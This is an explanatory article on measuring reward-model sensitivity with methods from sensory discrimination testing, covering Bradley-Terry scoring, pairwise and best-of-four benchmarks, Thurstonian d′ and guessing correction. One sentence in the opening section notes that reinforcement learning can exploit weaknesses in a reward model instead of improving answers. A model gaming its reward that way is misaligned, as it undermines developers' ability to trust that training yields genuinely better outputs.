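# Measuring the sensitivity of reward models with methods from sensory discrimination testing

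## How reward models are scored and how tasters are tested

A reward model is a program that scores answers to prompts. Developers of language models use reward models to train other models and to choose among candidate answers, so they need to know how well a reward model separates good answers from bad ones. They usually measure this by the share of cases in which the better answer gets the higher score. Food scientists have long had a similar problem in measuring how well people can tell two products apart by taste. Their field, sensory discrimination testing, has methods to correct for lucky guesses and to account for the same drink tasting slightly different each time.

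### What a reward model does

Reward models exist because good example answers are hard to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that there is rarely a single correct text for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. Developers therefore collect comparisons instead. In one example the survey takes from a public dataset, a person asked who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that positions change and that the person should check recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which gives the developers a prompt, an answer labelled better and an answer labelled worse.

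To turn many such pairs into a scoring program, developers usually take an existing language model, remove its final output layer and attach a small component that produces one number. They then fit the whole thing with a formula from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

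$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The model is fitted by adjusting its parameters to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of $-\log P$ over all the pairs. A pair contributes 0.31 to that average if the better answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point, so pairs in the wrong order affect the fit most.

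Only differences between scores matter here, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey. Adding five points to every score would not change any probability, so a score of 3.2 means little on its own. The useful quantity is the margin, the score of the better answer minus that of the worse one.

Once fitted, the reward model replaces the human judge. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, since training can otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving the answers. A simpler use, best-of-N sampling, involves no training. The language model writes N answers and the system keeps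 the one with the highest score. In Lambert's example, four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the system keeps the first.

Some developers replace the scoring component with an ordinary language model, which they prompt to compare or rate answers in words. This LLM judge serves the same purpose, but its ratings or comparisons can vary between runs on the same answers.

### Accuracy on pairs and on one good answer among four

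A benchmark for reward models is a fixed collection of prompts with answers that its builders have already sorted into better and worse. The oldest format pairs a better answer with a worse one. Pairwise accuracy is the fraction of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so scores of 2.0 for the better answer and 1.9 for the worse one count the same as scores of 2.0 and −3.0. The chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 1/2.

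Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, switched to a best-of-four format for most of their 1,865 prompts. Each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones. In one item a user asks for the root meaning of the word "politics" and wants an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four answers explain the Greek origin, but only one of them follows the emoji instruction. The reward model gets credit only if that answer outscores all three others, and guessing succeeds one time in four. Malik and colleagues wanted this lower chance level because it leaves more room between a guesser and a strong model, particularly on hard subsets where scores may sit close to guessing. (One subset, made of questions with several right answers, has its own scoring rule.)

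LLM judges can be given the same test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows them all four answers in shuffled order and asks for the best. Shuffling guards against bias towards whichever answer comes first. An ordinary reward model doesn't have this problem because it scores each answer separately.

The test format strongly affects a reward model's reported accuracy. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured pairwise and best-of-four accuracy on the same 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in each set were written in different styles, and each prompt fit exactly one of them. Of the 24 models tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, but its best-of-four accuracy was 49.16%. Zhou and Li take results like this as a sign that high pairwise accuracy does not guarantee good best-of-N selection. They may be right, but at least part of the drop comes from the format,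 since random guessing is correct 50% of the time with two answers and 25% with four.

Converting one figure into the other is also difficult, because it requires some account of how scores vary. If the good answer had to win three independent comparisons, with a 69.97% chance of winning each, it would win all three 34% of the time, but the observed figure is 49%. The comparisons aren't independent because the same good answer appears in all three, so when its score is high, it tends to win them all.

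Both of Zhou and Li's formulas require the better answer to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a mistake. One judge in the RMGAP tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rating each answer separately, scored below chance on both pairs (43.77%) and best-of-four (20.02%), probably because its ratings were often equal. A judge that gave every answer the same rating would score zero under these formulas, since the chance level of 1/2 for pairs assumes a forced choice.

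### Four tests with two lemonades

Sensory scientists do force the choice. Suppose a company makes two lemonades, A and B, that are identical except that B has slightly more sugar, and it wants to know whether people can taste the difference. It can use any of four common tests. Where a test's name includes "AFC", this stands for "alternative forced choice", and the number before it is the number of cups.

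| Test | What the taster gets | Question | Correct answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | One cup of A and one of B | Which is sweeter? | The cup of B | 1/2 |
| 3-AFC | Two cups of A and one of B | Which is sweetest? | The cup of B | 1/3 |
| Triangle | Two cups of one lemonade and one of the other | Which is the odd one out? | The single cup | 1/3 |
| Duo-trio | A cup marked "reference", then one cup of A and one of B under code numbers | Which one matches the reference? | The coded cup with the same lemonade as the reference | 1/2 |

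The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the triangle procedure in *Sensory analysis* (2021). Staff prepare the cups out of the tasters' sight, in equal amounts and at the same temperature, and label them with random three-digit numbers. If the two products differ in colour and the test is not about colour, staff dim the lights or use filters. There are six ways to arrange the cups (ABB, AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB), and staff use each equally often so that a habit of picking the middle cup does not affect a taster's chance of being right. Tasters are not allowed to answer "no difference". A taster who notices none picks a cup at random and records that it was a guess. A typical test for a difference has 24 to 30 tasters, preferably with one trial each.

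In the duo-trio test, the reference can be the same product throughout, which suits a panel that already knows one of the two lemonades from regular production. If neither is more familiar, the reference can alternate between A and B. ISO's *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Duo-trio test* describes the method as statistically less efficient than the triangle test but easier on the tasters. Both tests are also used outside the food industry. *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (Greengard, Hong and colleagues, 2026) lists uses in research on colour vision and smell and in industrial quality control.

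The 3-AFC and triangle tests can use the same three cups and have the same chance level, but the triangle test is harder. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, divides the tests by whether the instructions name the quality in question. In the two AFC tests, the instructions name it ("which is sweeter?"), so the taster can choose the strongest impression. In the triangle and duo-trio tests, they don't, so the taster has to compare how far apart the impressions are, which is a less effective strategy.

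A made-up trial shows why. Suppose a taster perceives the two cups of A as having sweetness 4.0 and 5.2, because perception varies, and the cup of B as having sweetness 5.6. If asked for the sweetest cup, the taster correctly picks B. If asked for the odd one out, a taster with the same impressions looks for the two cups that seem most alike. These are the 5.2 and 5.6 cups, so the taster wrongly names the 4.0 cup, which is an A.

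The triangle test leaves the quality unnamed because often nobody can name it in advance. A new supplier or a different bottle may change a drink in ways that the company cannot predict, and a panel told to attend to sweetness could miss a faint taste of plastic. The test works whatever the difference is, but it does not reveal the size or direction of that difference.

Reward model benchmarks have the form of AFC tests. A comparison of two answers corresponds to a 2-AFC trial in which the named quality is "better", and best-of-four corresponds to a 4-AFC trial. However, two cups of A come from the same jug, whereas three bad answers are different texts that may be bad in different ways. A panel also judges the same pair of drinks repeatedly, while a benchmark uses new answers for each prompt. These differences affect what counts as noise in a reward model, but the effect of guessing is calculated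 in the same way.

### What 60% correct means

A percentage correct is hard to interpret without knowing the test format, because the same score can be weak evidence of ability in one format and strong evidence in another. Suppose a judge gets 18 of 30 trials right, or 60%. Someone who only guesses would do at least that well 18% of the time on pairs, about once in 400 attempts in a triangle test, and about once in 20,000 on best-of-four. These figures follow from the binomial distribution, with chance levels of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

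Christensen describes three scales on which an evaluation could report the same result. The first is the probability of a correct answer, and the second corrects that probability for guessing. The third is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which expresses how far apart two products are relative to the noise in perception. The second and third scales bring in assumptions that the first does not. Correcting for guessing suggests that a taster either detects the difference or picks blindly. Calculating d′ requires assuming a shape for the noise and a rule for turning impressions into answers, and the lemonade trial shows that the choice of rule matters. Earlier editions of ISO's triangle and duo-trio standards emphasised the guessing model. The 2021 triangle standard and the revision of the duo-trio standard add material on the noisy-perception model, which is named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone.

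The measure an evaluator picks also has to work when the true difference is small. Sensory tests are most useful for changes that people can barely taste, but with such changes a slightly sensitive taster and a pure guesser get almost the same number of answers right. Some reward model benchmarks already test small differences. RM-Bench, for example, tests whether reward models respond to subtle differences in content when the style of an answer might mislead them.

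## From noisy perception to percent correct

To calculate d′, an evaluator needs a model of how a taster gets from a sip to an answer. Sensory scientists use one that Thurstone introduced in *Psychophysical Analysis* in 1927. It assumes that the same stimulus does not always produce the same impression. A lemonade tastes slightly sweeter on one sip than on the next, so a comparison of two lemonades depends on the impression each one makes at that moment.

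### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose a taster sips lemonade A many times. In Thurstone's model, the taster's impressions of its sweetness follow a normal distribution. The centre of this bell curve is how sweet A usually seems, and its spread is the noise in the taster's perception. Lemonade B has its own bell curve, centred a little higher. If the curves overlap, A will sometimes taste sweeter than B, and the taster will give a wrong answer without having guessed.

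Perceived sweetness has no natural zero or unit, so modellers can choose both. They usually centre A's curve at 0 and give both curves a standard deviation of 1. The centre of B's curve is then δ, the distance between the lemonades measured in standard deviations of the noise. If δ = 1, about 16% of the impressions of A are sweeter than the average impression of B.

Thurstone's method covers any attribute of which people can say "more" or "less", even if the attribute doesn't correspond to a measurable physical quantity. His examples include handwriting specimens ranked by general excellence.

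This version of the model assumes that the curves are normal and have equal spread, and that the impressions are independent. Thurstone was wary of the normal curve, which psychologists had often misused, and proposed checking that the distance between two stimuli comes out the same whichever third stimulus the experimenter compares them with. Most of Thurstone's own data came reasonably close to normal, but some stimuli failed.

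Equal spread is a riskier assumption for varied material. Thurstone expected judgments of a beautiful but unusual handwriting to vary more than judgments of an ordinary one. When spreads differ, the percentage correct no longer determines the distance. A pair of specimens one unit apart, each with a standard deviation of 1, would give 76% correct, and so would a pair two units apart, each with a standard deviation of 2. Practice can also change the result. Thurstone thought it narrows the spread without making either of two lights look brighter, so δ depends on both the stimuli and the judge.

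### Picking the strongest

In a 2-AFC trial, the taster has one impression of each lemonade, $X_A$ and $X_B$, and names the larger. The answer is correct when the difference $D = X_B - X_A$ is above zero. A difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is $\delta - 0 = \delta$. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, $1 + 1 = 2$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns $D$ into a standard normal variable, which gives

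$$P_{\text{2-AFC}} = P(D > 0) = P\!\left(\frac{D-\delta}{\sqrt 2} > -\frac{\delta}{\sqrt 2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and the last step uses the symmetry of the bell curve. With δ = 0 the formula gives 1/2, the score expected from pure guessing. With δ = 1 it gives Φ(0.707), or 76.0%.

If a taster is correct on a share $p$ of the trials, inverting the formula gives $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Psychologists have often used a score of 75% to define a "just noticeable" difference. That score corresponds to a d′ of 0.95, so a d′ of 1 is roughly one just noticeable difference.

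With more cups, B has to beat all the A's at once. Suppose that B's impression on some trial is $z$. Each cup of A falls below $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, so all $m-1$ of them do with probability $\Phi(z)^{m-1}$. Averaging over the possible values of $z$ gives the general formula

$$P_{m\text{-AFC}} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z-\delta)\,\Phi(z)^{m-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. For δ = 1 the result is 63.4% with three cups and 55.2% with four. The taster's perception is equally good in both cases, but each extra cup of A is another chance for an A to taste sweetest.

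The integral uses the same impression of B in every comparison, so it can convert pairwise accuracy into best-of-four accuracy without treating the comparisons as independent. In Zhou and Li's tests, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 69.97% on pairs, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.74. From that d′, the four-item formula predicts 46.9%, close to the observed 49.16%. Cubing the pairwise accuracy, which assumes three independent comparisons, gives only 34%. One close match doesn't establish that the perceptual model suits reward models, whose noise may have quite different causes.

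### Finding the odd one out

In a triangle test, the taster finds the two closest impressions and names the remaining cup as the odd one. Ralph Bradley, whose 1952 formula is now used to fit reward models, lists the possible arrangements of the impressions in *The Modified Triangle Test* (Bradley and Harmon, 1963). Three impressions on a line can fall in six orders, and in each order either the left or the right gap can be larger, which makes twelve arrangements. The taster is correct in the four where the single cup is at one end with the larger gap beside it. If the lemonades are identical, all twelve arrangements are equally likely, so the taster is correct by chance 4/12, or 1/3, of the time.

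The earlier made-up trial, in which two cups of A had sweetness 4.0 and 5.2, shows how much stricter this rule is. When asked for the sweetest cup, the taster is right if B comes out above 5.2. When asked for the odd one, the taster is right only if B is farther from the nearest A than the two A's are from each other. That gap is 1.2, so B must come out above 6.4 or below 2.8.

In general, B has to be more than one and a half times the gap away from the midpoint of the two A's. Call the impressions of A $X_1$ and $X_2$ and the impression of B $Y$. Bradley and Harmon rescale the quantities involved so that each has a standard deviation of 1:

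$$T = \frac{X_2 - X_1}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad R = \frac{2Y - X_1 - X_2}{\sqrt 6}.$$

$T$ measures the gap between the A's and has a mean of 0. $R$ measures how far B is from their midpoint and has a mean of $\delta\sqrt{2/3}$. The two are independent, and the condition for a correct answer becomes $|R| > \sqrt{3}\,|T|$. Averaging over all values of $T$ gives the formula in Christensen:

$$P_{\text{triangle}} = 2\int_0^\infty \left\{\Phi\!\left(\delta\sqrt{\tfrac23} - z\sqrt3\right) + \Phi\!\left(-\delta\sqrt{\tfrac23} - z\sqrt3\right)\right\}\varphi(z)\,dz.$$

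The first term inside the braces covers trials in which B tastes much sweeter than both A's. The second covers trials in which B happens to taste much less sweet than both, which also makes it the odd one. For δ = 1, the total is 41.8%.

The duo-trio test also relies on distances, but it has a simpler formula. Let $R$ now be the impression of the reference, $X$ the impression of the matching cup and $Y$ the impression of the other cup. The taster is correct when $X$ is closer to $R$ than $Y$ is. This happens when either $Y$ is above $X$ and $R$ is below the midpoint between them, or $Y$ is below $X$ and $R$ is above the midpoint.

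So only two signs matter, those of $Y - X$ and $X + Y - 2R$. The answer is correct when both are positive or both are negative. Both quantities have a mean of δ, and their standard deviations are $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt6$. They are also independent, because the variances of $X$ and $Y$ cancel in their covariance. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

$$P_{\text{duo-trio}} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\right)\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{\sqrt6}\right) + \left[1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\right)\right]\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{\sqrt6}\right)\right].$$

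For δ = 1 this is 0.760 × 0.658 + 0.240 × 0.342, or 58.2%. Christensen gives the same expression multiplied out.

### One difference and four percentages

Each formula is a psychometric function, a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer for every value of δ. The table shows some points on the four curves.

| δ | 2-AFC | 3-AFC | Triangle | Duo-trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
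| 1 | 76% | 63% | 42% | 58% |
| 2 | 92% | 87% | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% | 78% | 88% |

To estimate d′, an analyst finds the observed percentage on the test's curve and reads off the distance. The 2-AFC curve has an exact inverse, but for the other tests a computer has to search for the matching distance. On the triangle curve, for example, a distance of 1.0 gives 41.8% and 1.1 gives 43.4%, so a panel that gets 42% right has a d′ of about 1.01. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2024) includes calculations for all four tests with 100 trials each.

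| Test | Correct out of 100 | d′ | Variance of d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | 76 | 1.00 | 0.0377 |
| 3-AFC | 64 | 1.02 | 0.0279 |
| Triangle | 42 | 1.01 | 0.0985 |
| Duo-trio | 58 | 0.98 | 0.1140 |

The four percentages are very different but give almost the same d′. The estimates of d′ differ slightly from 1 because the number of correct answers has to be whole. The duo-trio estimate has about four times the variance of the 3-AFC estimate, so a duo-trio panel would need about four times as many trials to estimate d′ as precisely. A higher percentage correct doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate, since the 3-AFC test has a lower percentage correct than the 2-AFC test but a smaller variance.

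Using the wrong curve can produce a large error. If an analyst looked up the triangle panel's 42% on the 3-AFC curve, which starts from the same chance level, the estimated d′ would be about 0.3 instead of 1.

### The paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators

Tasters who did poorly at finding the odd cup among three could do much better at picking the strongest of the same three cups. Sensory scientists had no good explanation for this at first, and it became known as the paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators because the tasters seemed both able and unable to taste the difference. The result is hard to explain if a taster either detects a difference or guesses blindly, because someone who detects it should succeed at both tasks.

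The Dutch psychologist Jan Frijters resolved the paradox in 1979. He attributed the gap to the tasks, since only a person asked for the strongest sample knows in which direction the target differs (Schifferstein, 2022, in the obituary *Jan E.R. Frijters (1947–2022)*). He worked out the decision rule for each task and how many correct answers to expect from it, assuming that what the taster perceives doesn't change between tasks.

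We can use the formulas above to follow individual trials. Suppose that δ = 1 and a taster answers both questions from the same three impressions. In 37% of trials, both answers are right because B tastes much sweeter than both A's. In another 27%, B tastes sweetest but not by enough to stand out, so only the answer to "which is sweetest?" is right. In 5%, B tastes so much less sweet than the A's that only the answer to "which is odd?" is right. Both answers are wrong in the remaining 32%.

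A panel of 30 such tasters would average 19 correct answers to the question about sweetness and 12 or 13 to the question about the odd cup. With three cups, 15 correct out of 30 is the usual threshold for a statistically significant difference, so the panel would typically reach it on the sweetness question but not on the odd-cup question.

Something similar happened with preference. In early experiments, people received two samples of distilled water and one of tap water. They chose the tap water as their favourite more consistently than they identified it as the odd sample, and some researchers concluded that people are more sensitive when they judge what they like. *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity only if...* (Geelhoed, MacRae and Ennis, 1994) repeated the experiment with extra conditions. In two of these, the preference task had the same decision structure as the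 oddity task, and the advantage disappeared. A model in which everyone had the same d′, but a quarter of the people preferred distilled water, fitted all the data very well. The case is useful for thinking about judgments of quality because "which do you prefer?" can work as a forced choice even though it names no physical attribute.

### Testing whether d′ stays the same

If Frijters's explanation is right, the triangle and 3-AFC tests should give different percentages but the same d′. Frijters tested this with smells in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics* (1980). Eighteen employees of a poultry research institute sniffed paper strips dipped in linalyl acetate at seven concentrations. The middle concentration was the standard, and each trial combined it with one of the other six. On separate occasions, the participants looked for the odd strip, the strongest strip and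 the weakest strip. They sniffed each strip once, from left to right. Each percentage came from 54 answers.

The paradox was clear at the lowest concentration, about a third of the standard. The two groups of participants found the odd strip in 54% and 57% of trials, but they were correct in 80% of trials when asked for the strongest strip and in 91% when asked for the weakest.

Frijters converted the percentages to d′ and plotted them against the logarithm of the concentration ratio. If d′ doesn't depend on the test, the lines should have the same slope. The average slope was 3.90 for the triangle test and 3.56 for the forced-choice tests, so doubling the concentration added about 1.2 and 1.1 units of d′. The difference was not statistically significant. Using logistic curves instead of normal ones lowered the slopes slightly, to 3.63 and 3.41, but led to the same conclusion.

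Frijters considered the prediction strongly confirmed, which somewhat overstates the evidence from 18 people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in slopes runs from roughly −0.3 to 1.0, so the true triangle slope could be more than a quarter steeper. Individual estimates also varied a lot. For one strip slightly weaker than the standard, the four values of d′ ranged from 0.32 to 0.68, which Frijters attributed mainly to random error. The task order was also flawed, because everyone looked for the odd strip first and could have improved with practice before the forced-choice tasks. However, practice should have made the forced-choice slopes steeper, and they were slightly shallower.

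Children aged 6 to 12 compared three pairs of drinks for sweetness, using both the triangle and 3-AFC methods, with mixed results. For pure apple juice and juice at 75% strength, the children were right 62% of the time in the 3-AFC test and 43% in the triangle test. The corresponding values of d′, 0.97 and 1.09, did not differ significantly. The predictions held only partly for the other two pairs, one easy to tell apart (pure juice and juice at 60% strength) and the other very hard (fizzy drinks with different sweeteners). Sweeteners can differ in aftertaste as well as sweetness, so the children may not have been using the same quality in both tests.

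The basic model has another weakness, which appears when there is no difference to detect. Frijters included 324 trials with three identical strips. When asked for the strongest strip, people chose the first one 43% of the time and the last one 20% of the time. When asked for the weakest, they chose the last one most often (44%). Frijters attributes this to the nose adapting, so that each strip smells a little weaker than the one before. The three impressions then come from different bell curves, even though the strips are the same. In *Probabilistic Models for Sequential Taste Effects in Triadic Choice*, Ennis and O'Mahony (1995) developed models that allow for the order of tasting and for a habit of choosing certain positions. They applied these models to triangle and 3-AFC data from four people who tasted distilled water and weak salt solutions.

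### Differences in several qualities at once

So far, every impression has been a point on a single line. But a new recipe may change a lemonade's sweetness, sourness and smell together, so we need several numbers to describe each impression. In the multivariate version of Thurstone's model, an impression is a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, one for each quality. Repeated impressions of a product form a cloud around its centre. The cloud can be wider in some directions than in others, and a covariance matrix, written $\Sigma$, describes its shape.

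The decision rule still compares distances, so the modeller has to define distance in this space. Ordinary straight-line distance would give every quality equal weight, even one that the taster perceives very unreliably. The colour-vision studies that Greengard and colleagues build on use

$$\rho(x,y) = (x-y)^{\top} S^{-1} (x-y),$$

where $S$ is a weighted average of the two products' covariance matrices. Greengard and colleagues give a weight of 2/3 to the product that appears twice and 1/3 to the other. The formula divides differences by the noise. If sourness has a variance of 4 and sweetness a variance of 1, and the two vary independently, a difference of 2 in sourness counts as much as a difference of 1 in sweetness.

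With two or more qualities, the probability of a correct triangle or duo-trio answer has no closed form, so it can't be written as a formula in standard functions. The one-dimensional duo-trio formula worked because the answer depended only on two independent signs. In several dimensions, one cup can be sweeter but less sour than another, so there is no single "above" or "below". Each distance combines differences in every quality, and whether the answer is correct depends on all the coordinates of all three impressions. The probability is therefore an integral over $3d$ dimensions for $d$ qualities, or nine dimensions for three qualities. Researchers often estimate it by simulating many trials, but fitting a model to data requires repeating the estimate for many candidate settings.

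Greengard and colleagues reduce the work by changing coordinates. Shifting, rotating or stretching the whole space leaves the probability unchanged, because the distance rule changes with it. They move one product's centre to zero and then transform the space so that both clouds line up with the axes. This reduces a triangle problem with two qualities from ten numbers (four for the centres and six for the covariance matrices) to four, and one with three qualities from eighteen to six.

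They then trained a small neural network, with 369 parameters for the two-quality case, to approximate the probability from the remaining numbers. The network takes 0.04 microseconds per evaluation, while a simulation of comparable accuracy takes about 1,300 microseconds. On 6,000 colour-discrimination trials from one participant, their method fitted the full model in 0.30 seconds with a relative error of 0.8%. The simulation approach took 44 minutes and had a relative error of 2.9%.

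The duo-trio test becomes even simpler if the two products have clouds of the same shape, which is a reasonable approximation when the products are very similar. The probability of a correct answer then depends only on the number of qualities and the squared distance between the centres in units of noise. Two products that are one unit apart give 58.2% correct with one quality, but 56.7% if there is a second quality in which they don't differ, because the second quality adds noise to the taster's comparison but no useful information. An analyst who assumed a single quality would convert that 56.7% into a d′ of about 0.89 and slightly understate the difference. A 2-AFC taster who attended only to sweetness could ignore the extra noise and would still be correct 76% of the time.

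## Correcting for guessing, and why d′ differs from it

The simplest correction for lucky guesses assumes that an assessor either knows the answer or picks blindly. Suppose 30 people each do one triangle test, and 12 of them can taste the difference. Those 12 answer correctly. The other 18 guess, and a third of them pick the right cup, which adds 6 correct answers. The panel scores 18 out of 30, or 60%, although only 40% of the people could taste the difference.

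### Knowers and guessers

Let $p_d$ be the share of knowers, $p_g$ the chance level and $p_c$ the probability of a correct answer. Knowers are always right and guessers are right with probability $p_g$, so

$$p_c = p_d + (1-p_d)\,p_g, \qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad p_d = \frac{p_c-p_g}{1-p_g}.$$

The second formula gives guessing-corrected accuracy, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. Sensory scientists call it the proportion of discriminators. The same 18 correct answers out of 30 would imply 6 knowers in a test with pairs and 14 in a best-of-four test.

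The formula is easy to compute and seems easy to interpret. Jesionka, Rousseau and Ennis (2014), in *Transitioning from proportion of discriminators to a more meaningful measure*, say it appeals to researchers because they expect it to show how much a result matters. They argue for replacing it with Thurstonian measures and provide tables for making the switch.

Ennis made the main objection in 1993, arguing that people are rarely either pure knowers or pure guessers. Christensen agrees that assuming they are is almost always unreasonable. In Thurstone's model, a taster with δ = 1 never guesses but is right on only 76% of pairs. The correction converts this to 52% knowing and 48% guessing, but neither share corresponds to an actual set of trials.

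The corrected score depends on the test used, even when the taster's perception stays the same. This is a problem even if we use the score only as a summary, without accepting the assumptions behind it. The table shows how the score changes between tests for a taster whose δ is always 1.

| Test | Chance level | Accuracy | Guessing-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | 1/2 | 76.0% | 0.52 |
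| 3-AFC | 1/3 | 63.4% | 0.45 |
| 4-AFC | 1/4 | 55.2% | 0.40 |
| Duo-trio | 1/2 | 58.2% | 0.16 |
| Triangle | 1/3 | 41.8% | 0.13 |

The 3-AFC and triangle tests have the same chance level, so the correction for guessing is the same for both, but their corrected scores differ by a factor of more than three. Unlike d′, the correction doesn't account for each test's decision rule.

For reward models, the difference between 0.52 and 0.40 matters more, because benchmarks use pairs and best-of-four. Zhou and Li's results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B allow a rough test of the guessing correction against d′. The model's pairwise accuracy is 69.97%, or 40% after correcting for guessing. If it knew the answer 40% of the time and guessed otherwise, it would score 55% on best-of-four. Its actual score of 49.16% is closer to the 46.9% predicted from d′, though that prediction was too low. One possible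 reason is that the items vary in difficulty. If a benchmark mixed very easy items with items the model couldn't discriminate at all, the scores would match the know-or-guess formula exactly, even if no individual judgment was a matter of either knowing or guessing.

### How uncertain an estimate of d′ is

The share correct has a standard error of $\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)/n}$ for $n$ independent trials. The delta method carries this over to d′ by dividing by the slope of the test's curve at the estimate:

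$$\mathrm{se}(d') = \frac{\mathrm{se}(p_c)}{f'(d')},$$

where $f$ is the psychometric function and $f'$ its slope. The idea is that a short piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. If the curve rises by 0.2 for each unit of d′, an error of 0.04 in the share correct becomes an error of 0.2 in d′.

The 2-AFC panel that got 76 out of 100 right has a standard error of 0.043 for its accuracy. The slope of the curve at that point is $\varphi(d'/\sqrt2)/\sqrt2$, or 0.22, so the standard error of d′ is 0.043/0.22, or 0.19. The triangle panel that got 42 out of 100 right has a similar standard error for its accuracy, 0.049. But its curve is flatter, with a slope of 0.16, so the standard error of its d′ is 0.31.

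The conversion to guessing-corrected accuracy is linear, so the standard error is $\mathrm{se}(p_c)/(1-p_g)$. Correcting a pairwise result doubles both its distance from chance and its error bar, so the correction can't make an inconclusive result conclusive.

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works poorly when the curve relating d′ to accuracy bends or the estimate is near a limit, and its endpoints then depend on which scale is used. In one of Christensen's examples, a 3-AFC test gives 10 correct answers out of 15, so d′ is 1.12 with a standard error of 0.44. The interval calculated for d′ has an upper limit of 1.97, but the interval calculated for accuracy has an upper limit of 90.5%, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.27.

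Likelihood intervals avoid this. With $x$ correct answers out of $n$, the log-likelihood of a candidate accuracy $p$ is

$$\ell(p) = x\ln p + (n-x)\ln(1-p),$$

apart from a constant. It is highest for the accuracy that best explains the data. The 95% interval keeps every value of $p$ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of that maximum. Since each value of d′ corresponds to exactly one accuracy, the analyst keeps the same candidates on every scale. In the example, the interval for accuracy is 41.6% to 86.5%, and converting its ends gives 0.28 to 2.00 for d′, the same limits as a direct calculation. The interval is also allowed to be lopsided, as it should be when one side is close to chance or to a perfect score.

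### Below chance and at the ceiling

A panel of guessers will often score a little below chance. In Thurstone's model for these tests, the probability of a correct answer can't fall below chance if δ can't be negative, so Christensen's software sets the estimate of d′ to zero. It also omits the standard error, because an estimate of zero can only be too low. For 4 correct answers out of 15 in a 3-AFC test, the software reports a d′ of 0 with an interval from 0 to 0.72. With so few trials, an estimate of zero is compatible with a difference that people can taste.

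Setting a negative estimate to zero makes sense for a triangle test, where judges don't name a direction and so can't consistently get it backwards. In a forced choice, however, a judge asked for the better answer can reliably prefer the worse one. Malik and colleagues deliberately created such judges by training reward models on data with flipped preferences, and two of these models scored 21.9% and 6.1% overall on RewardBench 2. For comparison, a δ of −1 would produce about 7% on best-of-four. Replacing negative values with zero would make the worst of these models look as if it were merely guessing.

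Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, keeps the negative values for this reason. Laubrock asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and measured how strongly each model leaned towards "AI" for each text. The AUC is then the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher value than a randomly chosen human one. This equals pairwise accuracy over all pairs of one AI and one human text, so Laubrock converted it to d′ with the 2-AFC formula. In pilot work, the confidence ratings of the smallest model had AUCs between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the prompt, which corresponds to a d′ between −1.19 and −0.58. The ratings contained information about who wrote the texts, but they tended to be higher for human texts than for AI texts.

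Software can also get this wrong without warning. The R code that Bi and Kuesten published with *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* includes a line to make d′ negative for pairs below chance. However, an earlier line has already replaced any share $p$ below one half with $1-p$, so the later line never takes effect. The code therefore returns a d′ of +1.00 for 24 correct answers out of 100, the same as for 76.

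A perfect score has no finite d′, because the 2-AFC curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. Laubrock handles this by capping the AUC at $1-1/(2m)$, where $m$ is the number of texts in the smaller class. The largest d′ the study can report is therefore 3.64 with 100 pairs of statements and 4.54 with 748. Two models with perfect scores could differ by 0.9 in d′ just because one was tested on more pairs. Laubrock notes this and adds that the cap compresses differences close to it.

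When a reward model gets every pair right, a lower limit on d′ is more informative than a capped estimate. If it gets 100 out of 100 independent pairs right, the likelihood interval for d′ starts at about 2.9 and has no upper end. With 748 out of 748, the interval starts at about 4.0. The higher limit correctly reflects the stronger evidence from the longer test, and readers are less likely to mistake test length for a property of the model.

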